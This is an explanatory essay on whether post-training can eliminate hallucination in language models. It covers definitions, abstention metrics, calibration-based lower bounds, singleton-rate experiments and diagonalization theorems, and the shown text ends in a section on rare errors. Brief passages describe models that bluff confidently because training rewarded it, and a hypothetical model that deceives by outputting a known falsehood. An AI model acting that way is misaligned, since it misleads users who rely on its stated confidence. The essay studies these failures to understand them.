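# Whether post-training can eliminate hallucination in language models, and what limits remain

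## What hallucination, post-training and abstention mean

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes state plausible falsehoods as if they were facts. Researchers call these falsehoods hallucinations, and they disagree about whether further training could ever eliminate them. Suppose someone asks a model for a person's birthday, and the date appears nowhere in the text from which the model learned. If the model guesses a day and month, it has about a 1 in 365 chance of being correct, and otherwise it states a falsehood. It may instead abstain, which means that it declines to answer, for example by saying "I don't know".

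In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-source model, nearly this question. They asked for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told the model to respond only if it knew. Instead of abstaining, the model gave a different date in each of three attempts: 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since Kalai was born in autumn.

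### How a model is trained

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers collect a very large body of text and adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gives high probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. Nobody labels the statements in this text as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that the model receives only positive examples of fluent language, which leads it to make some false statements even when the training text contains none.

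The result is a base model. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, describes it as an initial chatbot that applies the next-word predictor repeatedly. A base model continues text. After "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", it will tend to produce a date, because dates usually follow such words.

Post-training is all the later training that changes how the base model responds. One common method, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on prompts paired with responses that developers want it to imitate. If some of those responses are "I don't know", the model can learn to give that answer too.

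In preference training, people compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and training then makes responses like it more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first uses these comparisons to train a separate model that scores responses. A variant, RLAIF, uses judgments from an AI system instead, while direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the scoring model and trains on the comparisons directly. Kalai and colleagues credit all three methods with reducing hallucinations, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

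Reinforcement learning can also be done without preference judgments. The model generates responses, a rule or a program scores them, and training raises the probability of those that score well. The rule can also assign a score to abstaining. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines methods including TruthRL, which gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error.

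### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as true. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarization researchers then used it for any passage that the source document did not support, even a true one. Chatbots often have no source document, and the meaning shifted towards false statements about the world. The shift matters for measurement because, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) measures whatever its definition of hallucination covers.

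Contradicting the prompt is a different fault, though the two often occur together. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) imagine a user who supplies a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, then asks where the document says they took place. "Paris" is where they were actually held, but it is the wrong answer because it contradicts the document. Bang and colleagues call a conflict with the input an intrinsic hallucination and reserve "extrinsic" for conflicts with the training data. Both faults occurred when Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK and it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. Both counts are false, and both contradict the spelling given in the prompt.

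Outdated knowledge is harder to classify. If a model's training text ends in September 2023 and someone asks it at the end of 2024 when the latest Summer Olympics were, it answers with the Tokyo Games of 2021. Bang and colleagues don't count this as a hallucination, because the answer agrees with what the model learned in training. They call it a failure of factuality. The answer is still false, and would be scored as wrong on a test that compares answers with the world. But it has a different cause from the invented birthday and needs a different remedy. Newer data or a web search would correct it, while training the model to abstain when unsure might not, because nothing in the training data gave grounds for doubt.

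Deliberate deception is also different, because a deceptive model would have the right answer available and output a false one in order to mislead. In the birthday case, the model probably had no right answer to conceal. Liu and colleagues describe an intermediate case, which they call incentive or reward errors, where the model may in some sense register its uncertainty but its training has led it to sound confident anyway. They want to exclude these errors and reserve "hallucination" for a mistaken internal picture of the world. However, their formal definition still covers them, because it depends only on whether the output contains a false claim, and both bluffs and honest mistakes do. The broader definition is probably better for counting errors, since a grader who has only the output cannot tell a bluff from an honest mistake.

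### Hard cases

Suppose the model replies that the person was "possibly born in March", and the true month is October. On a plain reading it has not hallucinated, because it did not present March as a fact. Liu and colleagues insist that evaluators distinguish "X is likely true" from "X is true", and they would check a hedge only where it makes a falsifiable claim, such as "70% likely". A single outcome cannot refute a 70% claim, so evaluators have to collect many of them and check whether about 70% are true, as they would be for a well-calibrated model. A model that put "possibly" before every sentence would make no errors on the plain reading, but it would be no more reliable. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, set hedges aside and sort responses into correct, incorrect and abstaining, which they admit is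 deliberately simple.

Hallucination rates can be measured by response or by claim. Kalai and colleagues count a response as an error if it contains one or more falsehoods, though they add that degrees of hallucination would be natural here. Under their definition, a biography with one wrong date among forty claims is an error, though only 2.5% of its claims are false. If every claim had an independent 2.5% chance of being false, only about 36% of forty-claim biographies would be free of error. Even if that chance were one in a thousand, about 4% of the biographies would still contain a mistake, so eliminating errors is much harder for long texts than for short answers.

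Requested fiction is easier to classify, because nobody presents the false sentences in a story about a dragon in Paris as true. Statements about fiction are harder. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model is told that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and then asked where he lives. It replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher on summarization would mark this answer wrong, while a researcher on general question answering would mark it right. Liu and colleagues conclude that every test needs a stated reference world, whether that is a document, a database or the actual facts, and a rule for which source takes precedence when sources conflict.

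When a question is ambiguous, only the user knows which meaning they intended. For example, a user might ask about phones and mean landlines, and the model might give a correct answer about cellphones. Kalai and colleagues concede that their definition of error cannot handle such cases, because it depends only on the prompt and the response. Asking the user to clarify avoids the problem, and graders commonly treat such a request as an abstention. A model can also acknowledge the ambiguity and still hallucinate. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for, ChatGPT first noted that the letters can mean different things in different contexts, then falsely gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings.

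### Whether an abstention counts as a failure

Definitions of hallucination differ most on whether "I don't know" counts as one. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, assume a ground-truth function that gives every input exactly one correct output, and they count any other output as hallucination. Read literally, this makes "I don't know" a hallucination whenever the correct output is a date. But in a side remark they allow a model to refuse as many questions as it likes and grant that one which never answers never hallucinates. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, replace the single correct output with a set of acceptable ones, and whoever defines the set decides whether it includes "I don't know".

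Others count only false assertions. Kalai and colleagues place "I don't know" among the valid responses. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, considers yes-or-no questions and counts a hallucination only when the system answers "yes" or "no" and is wrong. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) instead defines a hallucination as an answer given when the model should have abstained. In one of the paper's tests, the model is asked 100 questions without supporting evidence, and every answer counts against it, even if the answer is true.

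Much of the dispute about whether hallucination is inevitable depends on whether abstentions count as failures. If they do, a model with no hallucinations must give the right birthday for everybody, including people whose birthdays have never been published. No training could achieve that, and OpenAI itself says accuracy will never reach 100%, because a model cannot find the answers to some questions. If abstentions do not count, a model that always abstains has no hallucinations. So Xu and colleagues can call hallucination inevitable, and OpenAI can call it avoidable because models can abstain, without contradicting each other.

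Even with the definition settled, Xu and colleagues add that a model which answers at least some questions outside its training data will still hallucinate under some choice of ground truth. Imamura grants that a system that abstains on every question is trivially safe, and takes the substantive question to be how large a class of questions a system can answer with a guarantee of never being wrong.

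### Five ways to score the same model

Abstention predates language models. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 derived the best rule for balancing classification errors against the penalty for refusing to classify. In 2010, Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener recast the problem as a trade-off between risk and coverage, where coverage is the share of questions the model answers.

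Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 10 incorrectly, and abstains on the other 30. The last column of the table shows the result of then withholding half of its 70 answers at random, which leaves 30 right, 5 wrong and 65 abstentions.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | After random withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: right answers among all questions | 60/100 | 60% | 30% |
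| Error rate: wrong answers among all questions | 10/100 | 10% | 5% |
| Coverage: answers given among all questions | 70/100 | 70% | 35% |
| Wrong answers among answers given | 10/70 | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Wrong answers among questions not answered correctly | 10/40 | 25% | 7.1% |

Withholding half the answers at random halves the error rate without any judgment about which answers are doubtful. Zhang and colleagues use this to argue that a lower error rate need not mean better decisions about when to abstain. Any single score over all questions assigns a value to abstaining. Accuracy counts an abstention the same as a wrong answer, the error rate counts it the same as a right one, and accuracy minus error rate (50 points here) counts it as halfway between the two. They prefer to report coverage together with risk, the share of wrong answers among those given, and to compare two models only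 at the same coverage.

The measure in the bottom row comes from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions. It shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. (The denominator also includes partly correct answers, but this example has none.) Even a model that gets 99 questions right and one wrong scores 100%, the worst possible result, because it did not abstain on the one question it missed. Jackson and colleagues call this measure the "hallucination rate", but Zhang and colleagues use the same term for the share of wrong answers among all questions. The model in the table therefore has a hallucination rate of 25% by the first definition and 10% by the second. Percentages from different papers are comparable only if they have the same denominator.

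### Three senses of "in principle"

The claim that post-training could eliminate hallucination "in principle" can mean at least three things, and they differ greatly in strength.

The claim that hallucination can be eliminated may mean only that an error-free model can exist, which is easy to show. Kalai and colleagues describe a program with a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers. It gives the chemical symbol for gold, works out 3+8, and responds "I don't know" to anything its database and calculator can't answer.

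The claim that post-training can eliminate hallucination may mean that training can find an error-free model with an amount of data and computation that someone could supply. The existence of such a model does not guarantee this. A base model that exactly matched an error-free training distribution would make no errors, but Kalai and colleagues note that it would need a prohibitive amount of data. Suzuki and colleagues prove that the probability of hallucination can come arbitrarily close to zero if the training data are good and plentiful enough. Their result is more relevant than a proof that an error-free model exists, because it concerns training, but it does not show whether anyone could gather the data.

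Eliminating hallucination may also mean producing an error-free model that still answers enough questions to be useful. It is easy to train a model to say "I don't know" to everything, but nobody would want to use it. Scores can hide this problem: the main index of Jackson and colleagues subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so a model that never answered would score zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025. How many questions a model needs to answer depends on its use and on how much harm a mistake would do. Kalai and colleagues observe that a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. OpenAI's argument that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain establishes that an error-free model can exist, but not how many questions such a model could still answer or what it would take to train one.

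## Why pretraining produces errors even from error-free data

Base models reproduce some of the falsehoods in their training text, but removing those falsehoods would not eliminate errors. In a September 2025 preprint, published in revised form in *Nature* in April 2026, Kalai and colleagues proved that a base model should still make errors if all its training text were true, and even if much of that text consisted of abstentions. Their proof links generating valid text to recognizing it. Once a model has learned which texts are likely, anyone can use its probabilities to sort valid texts from false ones. For some facts, such as birthdays missing from the data, no sorting method can work, and this leads to errors in the text the model generates.

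### From generating text to recognizing it

Kalai and colleagues start with a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into errors, which contain at least one falsehood, and valid texts. "I don't know" counts as valid. The training text comes from a source that produces each valid text with some probability and never produces an error. A base model also assigns each text a probability, and its error rate is the total probability it assigns to errors.

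Kalai and colleagues consider a task they call "Is it valid?", which is to label texts as valid or erroneous. Half the test texts come from the source, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. Misspellings such as "Greatings" are easy to label because spelling follows learnable rules, but nothing in the sentence "Colin Merivale's birthday is 8/29" shows that the date is wrong.

Any base model can do this task by labeling a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible errors, and labeling it an error otherwise. This cutoff is the probability each error would have if a model produced only errors, all equally often. The misclassification rate is the share of test texts that this rule labels wrongly, and random guessing would have a rate of one half.

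The theorem holds for any source without errors and any model:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid texts ÷ number of errors) − δ

The ratio is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers, one right answer and the option of abstaining. The last term, δ (delta), measures a weak kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between the shares of source text and model output that score above the cutoff. If those shares are 50% and 40%, δ is 10 percentage points. A model with a misclassification rate of 10%, a ratio of 0.5% and a δ of 2 percentage points must have an error rate of at least 17.5%.

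A more general version covers prompts. The cutoff then applies to the probability of a response given its prompt, and the ratio is the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of erroneous responses to any prompt.

### The proof, above and below the cutoff

The rule labels every text above the cutoff as valid, so its mistakes there are errors to which the model gives a probability of more than 1/E, where E is the number of errors in the test. Errors make up half the test and are all equally common in it, so each one accounts for 1/(2E) of the test. The errors above the cutoff therefore contribute at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the misclassification rate.

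Below the cutoff, the rule labels everything as an error, so its mistakes are valid texts to which the model assigns low probability. Source text makes up half the test, so if 30% of source text falls below the cutoff, these mistakes account for 15% of the test. The model's output must fall below the cutoff about as often as source text does, so at least 30% minus δ of the time. Very little of that output can be valid, because each valid text below the cutoff has a probability of at most 1/E, and all of them together have at most the number of valid texts divided by E. The rest of the output below the cutoff is errors. Adding the parts above and below the cutoff gives the theorem.

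### Why training keeps δ small

Pretraining minimizes a loss called cross-entropy, averaged over the source text. The loss for each text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it.

In the model with 50% of source text but only 40% of its own output above the cutoff, suppose the probability of every text above the cutoff is multiplied by a factor s, and all the probabilities are then rescaled to sum to one. The average loss changes by −0.5 ln s + ln(0.4s + 0.6). The slope at s = 1 is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so raising s lowers the loss. The loss keeps falling until s = 1.5, when texts above the cutoff make up 50% of the model's output too.

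In general, the size of the slope at s = 1 is exactly δ. Whenever δ is above zero, a simple rescaling would improve the model. A model trained to a local minimum should already include that improvement, as long as it is flexible enough to approximate the rescaling.

A small δ is easy to achieve. A model that gave every plausible text the same probability would have a δ of zero, because neither its output nor the source text would ever score above the cutoff. Yet nearly everything it produced would be false.

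Experiments support the idea that base models are calibrated. OpenAI found that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested free-form answers in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters were reliably calibrated on four datasets when they answered in a word or a sentence, meaning that when their confidence was about 70%, they were right about 70% of the time. Post-trained models were not reliably calibrated, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step before answering.

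Nakkiran and colleagues explain the result much as Kalai and colleagues explain a small δ. If a model is 70% confident on questions where it is right only 60% of the time, lowering the probability it gives those answers would reduce the loss. But Nakkiran and colleagues measured whether confidence matches accuracy, while δ compares the model's output with its source at a single cutoff, so the evidence that δ is small is indirect.

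### Three models that make no errors

The theorem has to be consistent with models that obviously never err. Suppose 5% of source text is "I don't know", and 20% of the source's next output will be text that never appeared in the training data. The table omits the small ratio term.

| Model | Twice the misclassification rate | δ | Lower bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the source | about 0% | 0% | 0% |
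| Always "I don't know" | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Recites a random training text | 20% | 20% | 0% |

The exact copy gives nearly everything the source produces a probability above the cutoff, so it also classifies almost all valid text correctly. The model that always abstains classifies only "I don't know" as valid and misclassifies the other 95% of source text. But all of its output lies above the cutoff, compared with 5% of source text, so its δ is 95%, which cancels the bound. The same happens on a smaller scale with the model that recites its data.

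Pretraining is unlikely to produce any of these three models. An exact copy of the source would need too much data. The other two assign zero probability to text that the source produces, so their cross-entropy on new source text is infinite. Still, the reciting model shows that the argument about δ depends on the model learning more than its training sample. Its δ is zero when measured against its own training data, and its miscalibration would show up only on new text from the source.

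### Facts with no pattern

The theorem becomes informative once the minimum misclassification rate is known. Kalai and colleagues work this out for what they call arbitrary facts, where knowing one answer doesn't help with another. Each prompt, such as a request for somebody's birthday, has a set of possible answers, and the correct one is picked at random, independently of the other prompts. The source gives the correct answer to each prompt with some fixed probability and otherwise says "I don't know". Some prompts appear far more often than others. Einstein's birthday appears many times, while an obscure person's might appear once, in an obituary.

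A model can memorize every answer in its training data, so its difficulty is with answers that the source would give but the data don't contain. The missing mass is the probability that the next item from a source will be new. Nobody can count it directly, because it concerns what the data lack, but Alan Turing found that it can be estimated by the share of the sample made up of items that appear exactly once. This works because an example picked at random is absent from the rest of the sample only if it appears once, so the share is the chance that the example would have been new to someone who had seen all the others.

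The singleton rate applies this to questions and answers. It is the number of prompts answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples. Suppose ten training examples include Einstein's birthday six times, Marie Curie's twice, and the birthdays of two obscure people once each. The singleton rate is 2/10 (20%), even though half of the four people appear only once.

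With N training examples, the following bound holds with a probability of at least 99%, whatever algorithm trains the model:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 ÷ (fewest wrong answers to any prompt) − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

The table applies this to birthdays, with 364 wrong dates per person and a hypothetical singleton rate of 20%. The last row comes from a companion result by Kalai and colleagues, who construct a perfectly calibrated model and prove that its error rate is almost certainly no higher than the figure shown.

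| | 100 million examples | 1 million examples |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton rate | 20% | 20% |
| Subtract 2/364 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Subtract the allowance for chance | 1.5% | 11.8% |
| Lower bound for any model | 18.0% − δ | 7.7% − δ |
| Upper bound for the constructed model | 20.1% | 21.2% |

With 100 million examples, any model with a small δ gets about 18% or more of its responses wrong, and the constructed model shows that the true minimum cannot be much higher. With a million examples, the guaranteed minimum falls to about 8%, because a smaller sample gives a less certain estimate of the missing mass and the proof must include a larger allowance for chance. The lower figure does not mean that training on less data leads to fewer errors. Below roughly 330,000 examples, the allowance uses up the whole 20%, and the bound no longer guarantees any errors.

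Answers absent from the data cannot influence training, so Kalai and colleagues treat them as if they were drawn at random after training has finished. Suppose the rule from the "Is it valid?" task labels 73 of the 365 possible birthdays of an unseen person as valid. The true date, drawn afterwards, has an 80% chance of being labelled an error, and on average 20% of the wrong dates are labelled valid. The test gives equal weight to valid texts and errors, so the rule is wrong half the time. Any number other than 73 gives the same result, since labelling more dates as valid reduces one kind of mistake by as much as it increases the other. The misclassification rate is therefore at least about half the missing mass, and the theorem doubles this bound to about the full missing mass.

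The constructed model repeats every answer it has seen, so its errors come from unseen prompts. On those, it abstains exactly as often as the source does and otherwise picks a date at random, which is wrong 364 times out of 365. The people who wrote the source text gave a date when they knew it, but a calibrated model gives dates just as often without knowing them. Adding abstentions to the training text therefore doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the text would have to abstain on nearly all the questions whose answers the model has not seen.

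### The earlier theorem and its assumptions

This bound extends a result by Kalai and Vempala in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). They showed that, for models that generate statements without a prompt and never abstain, the hallucination rate is at least about the singleton rate minus the model's miscalibration. Their measure of miscalibration is stricter than δ because it compares the model with its source at every level of probability, not just at one cutoff.

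"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" gives the example of a sentence about a woman named Alexa Wilkins, who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday because the reviews were good. People often write sentences like this, so a phone keyboard that suggests the next word should treat them as likely. But if a program made up such a sentence, it would almost certainly be false. Pretraining rewards prediction, and a model that predicts text well will therefore generate falsehoods of this kind.

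Kalai and Vempala expected this to matter most for unremarkable details, such as those in the notes of public meetings. They pointed out that in many datasets, however large, a constant fraction of the distinct items appears exactly once. The singleton rate can still fall as the dataset grows, because it is the number of these items divided by the total number of examples, which can grow faster than the number of distinct items. More data may therefore help, but slowly.

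Their theorem also assumes that nothing in the training data makes one unseen statement more likely to be true than another. This is reasonable for sandwiches and birthdays, but not for arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule, or for much of science. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, instead assume that the data make some unseen statements plausible without showing whether they are true. If each plausible candidate has a 50% chance of being true, a model that proposes such candidates will on average make one discovery for every falsehood.

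They then trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and tested them on results newer than the models' training data. Models trained on data with more singletons made more correct proposals. This suggests that models trained on data with more singletons will make more statements that go beyond that data. Whether those statements are false depends on how closely the subject follows patterns.

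### Errors from a poor model

Singletons, facts that appear only once in the training data, cannot explain every hallucination. Authors list their publications on web pages and CVs, and other people cite them, so few references should be singletons. Yet invented references have been among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself may be the cause, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

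The general theorem also applies when no setting of a model's parameters would let it separate valid responses from errors. The model's misclassification rate is then high however much data it has, so its error rate must also be high unless δ is large enough to offset this. For multiple-choice questions with one right answer and no option to abstain, Kalai and colleagues prove a version without δ. With C choices, the error rate is at least 2(1 − 1/C) times the lowest misclassification rate that this type of model can reach.

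"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives the example of the trigram model, a standard type in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the previous two. Suppose it has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". The two preceding words are "out of" in both sentences, so the model cannot tell them apart. Its misclassification rate is 1/2, and with two choices, the rate at which it generates wrong completions must also be at least 1/2. No amount of training data and no kind of post-training would change this, because the model can use only the previous two words.

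Counting letters is a modern case. DeepSeek-V3, which miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before it answers, spells the word out one letter at a time and gets the right count. Kalai and colleagues assume that the two had similar training data and conclude that R1 is simply the better model for this task. A better model can correct this kind of error, but when asked for an unpublished birthday it can improve only by abstaining.

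### Testing the relation between singletons and hallucination

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the earlier theorem by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They began with bigram models, which predict each word or name from the one before it. Each fact listed six items from the film database IMDb: an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. They trained each model on 10,000 statements and had it generate 10,000 more. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. It stayed well below the singleton rate because miscalibration, which the theorem subtracts from the singleton rate, also rose.

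They then made models miscalibrated on purpose while keeping the singleton rate fixed. In a bigram model trained on 5,000 statements, counting 312 of them (about 6%) one extra time halved the hallucination rate in some cases. Counting every statement one extra time had no effect because it left the proportions unchanged.

The same method had mixed results in neural networks. Miao and Kearns fine-tuned four small language models (two T5 and two GPT-2) on synthetic biographies with seven attributes each. Lower singleton rates again meant fewer hallucinations. When the singleton rate was about 28%, repeating 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training reduced hallucinations by about 40% in the smallest T5 model. However, the model's accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same after the repetition, whereas it kept improving slightly without it.

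In the GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots, late repetition increased hallucinations, and early repetition reduced them by only 8–10%. Evidently only some kinds of miscalibration help, as we would expect from the theorem, which sets a minimum error rate that a badly calibrated model can easily exceed. Miao and Kearns also found that the exact relation between the three quantities varied widely with the type of model and the data. Their experiments support the direction of the effect but don't show how large it is in a frontier model trained on trillions of words.

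### Why an error-free model must be miscalibrated

If the error rate is zero, the theorem implies that δ is at least twice the misclassification rate, minus the small ratio term. In the example with 100 million training examples, an error-free model would need a δ of at least about 18%. An error-free model must therefore either be miscalibrated or assign a probability above the cutoff to nearly everything its source produces.

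Cross-entropy training pushes a base model towards a small δ, so a base model that is not a near-perfect copy should make errors. Post-training can pursue other goals, such as rewarding abstention, which moves probability from made-up dates to "I don't know". This increases δ and allows the error rate to fall. Supervised fine-tuning also minimizes cross-entropy, and the theorem applies to it with the fine-tuning examples as the source. But developers choose those examples and can include abstentions wherever the model lacks the fact. The bound therefore constrains base models but not, by itself, post-trained ones, which is why Kalai and colleagues regard hallucination as avoidable.

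Miscalibration alone is not enough to prevent hallucination, however. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use the setting of Kalai and Vempala, where nothing in the data separates unseen truths from unseen falsehoods. They prove that a model that ever makes statements outside its training data will almost certainly make some false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. If it spreads its probability over many unseen statements, nearly all of them are false, and if it concentrates on a few, it has no way to pick the true ones. Das and Srivastava add that feedback on a model's outputs could reduce hallucination even if the model keeps making new statements, because the feedback supplies information that the training text lacks. For arbitrary facts, then, post-training has to teach the model to abstain or give it new information about which statements are true.

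## The argument that post-training can reach zero, and the theorems against it

In its 2025 announcement of the paper by Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI took up the claim that hallucinations are inevitable and answered: "They are not, because language models can abstain when uncertain." The reasoning behind this answer comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Abstaining is not an error.
2. A model that answers only from a checked table of facts and a calculator, and otherwise abstains, never makes an error.
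3. The theorem about base models guarantees errors only if the model stays calibrated, meaning that δ is small.
4. Post-training can give up that calibration.
5. Therefore, the theorem about base models does not rule out a post-trained model that makes no errors.

### Testing the premises

If a hallucination is a false statement, an abstention is an error only when it is itself false. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) gives the example of a model that has learned that two countries held talks and that one of them wanted a trade agreement, but not how the talks ended. Asked about the outcome, the model can truthfully answer that it has no information about it. But it would be false to answer that it isn't certain about any aspect of the talks, because it has learned some facts about them. Kalai and colleagues avoid this complication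 by counting every "I don't know" as valid.

The paper's model with a table and a calculator gives the chemical symbol for gold and works out 3+8. It is too narrow to misread a question, so it can be wrong only if an entry in the table is wrong. Someone who asks "What letters do chemists use for gold?" gets "I don't know", because that exact question is not in the table. A program that accepted paraphrases could misjudge whether two questions mean the same thing. If a user asked for the capital of Georgia, it might answer Tbilisi when the user meant the American state.

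This program proves that an error-free model exists. It isn't a neural network, but a large enough network could reproduce any finite table and so behave the same way. That doesn't show that training would produce such a network. The programmer who wrote the table knew which answers were correct, whereas post-training adjusts an existing network in small steps, each meant to improve its score on a sample of prompts. A good score on those prompts doesn't guarantee that the network will abstain when it should on others. The hard part is getting it to abstain on the questions it would get wrong while still answering the rest. OpenAI points out that this can be easier for a model with less knowledge. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline every question in Māori, while a model with some knowledge of it has to estimate its confidence.

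The premise about calibration is correct, except that the theorem for multiple-choice questions has no δ. If a model must pick an option, giving up calibration doesn't help, so the argument works only where the model can abstain.

Post-training can make δ large. In the 2026 version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues write that aligned models "should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated". By "poorly calibrated" they mean having a large δ, which doesn't require overconfidence, because δ measures only how closely a model's output resembles its source. Suppose a model gives a birthday only when it is at least 99% confident, and its confidence is accurate. It will give far fewer dates than the people who wrote the source text, so its δ will be large, but at least 99% of the dates it gives will be right. In the 2025 preprint, they call this kind of behavior "behavioral calibration".

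However, a 99% confidence threshold still allows up to one wrong answer in every hundred. To guarantee zero errors, a model that uses its own confidence to decide whether to answer must answer only when it is certain, and a model that is never fully certain would never answer. The table doesn't have this problem, because its entries are known to be true.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the argument removes only one obstacle to eliminating hallucination. Other researchers have proved theorems about all computable models, however they are trained, and these still apply when post-training changes δ.

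### Choosing the truth to contradict the model

Xu and colleagues treat a language model as a program that takes any string, always finishes, and returns a string. A ground-truth function gives the one correct output for each input. The model can train on any finite number of correct examples for any finite amount of time, which is unrealistically generous. They say a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one input wrong. They prove that for every model there is a ground truth that a computer could calculate and on which the model hallucinates.

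The proof uses diagonalization, a method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It lists models down the side of a table and questions along the top, then chooses the correct answers so that the first model is wrong about the first question, the second model is wrong about the second question, and so on. Here are three models and three questions, with whole numbers as answers.

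| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Model B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Model C | 1 | I don't know | I don't know |
| Truth that differs from the diagonal | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Truth that differs from every model so far | 1 | 2 | 1 |

We get the fourth row by adding one to each answer on the diagonal. Model A answers 0 to Question 1 and Model B answers 0 to Question 2, so the truth for both questions is 1. Model C abstains on Question 3, so any number differs from its response, and the table uses 0. The same method works for an infinite list, in which each stage of a model's training has its own row.

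Model A still gets Questions 2 and 3 right under this truth. To prevent this, the last row uses the smallest number that no model so far has given for each question. For Question 3, the three models respond with 0, 2 and "I don't know", so the truth is 1. Model A is now wrong on every question, and Model B is wrong from Question 2 onwards. In an infinite table, every model would fail on infinitely many questions.

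Model C has given one correct answer and abstained twice, so its number of errors depends on how abstentions are treated. Under Xu and colleagues' definition, both abstentions are hallucinations because the correct outputs are numbers. If abstentions aren't errors, Model C has made no errors.

Xu and colleagues reply that once a model answers a question outside its training data, they can choose a true answer that contradicts the model's. For example, if Question 1 was not in Model C's training data, they can set the question's true answer to 2.

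But this reply depends on changing the ground truth. The calculator correctly gives 11 for 3+8, though it would be wrong under a ground truth that defined the sum as 12. Xu and colleagues have shown that no model is right under every conceivable ground truth, but a user only needs a model that is right under the actual one.

Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, similarly objects that any model can be wrong in a world designed to contradict it, and adds that a question can have many correct answers because different sentences can mean the same thing. A further objection is that real prompts and responses have a maximum length, so they are finite in number and a large enough training set could include them all. This is true in theory but irrelevant in practice, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of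 100 tokens.

One version of the theorem is harder to dismiss because it uses the same truth for every model. All current language models run in polynomial time, which means the number of steps they take grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Xu and colleagues can put all such models in one list and construct a single truth that is too hard for any of them to compute, so they all fail on it. But a model can still say that a question is too hard for it.

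Xu and colleagues also conclude that a model cannot eliminate its hallucinations by checking its own answers or reasoning step by step, because the model together with its checks is another program in the list. But they say their theorem for individual models does not apply to a model that gets information about the truth from outside its training examples, for instance from a database or a calculator. The theorem therefore does not cover the model with a table and a calculator. They leave open whether getting information this way would scale to real tasks.

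### Infinitely many errors that almost never occur

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the diagonal argument and concludes from the infinite number of errors that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". But errors on infinitely many questions can still be rare. Suppose half of all users ask Question 1, a quarter ask Question 2, an eighth ask Question 3, and so on. A model that gets every question after the twentieth wrong makes infinitely many errors, but only roughly one user in a million will ask one of those questions.

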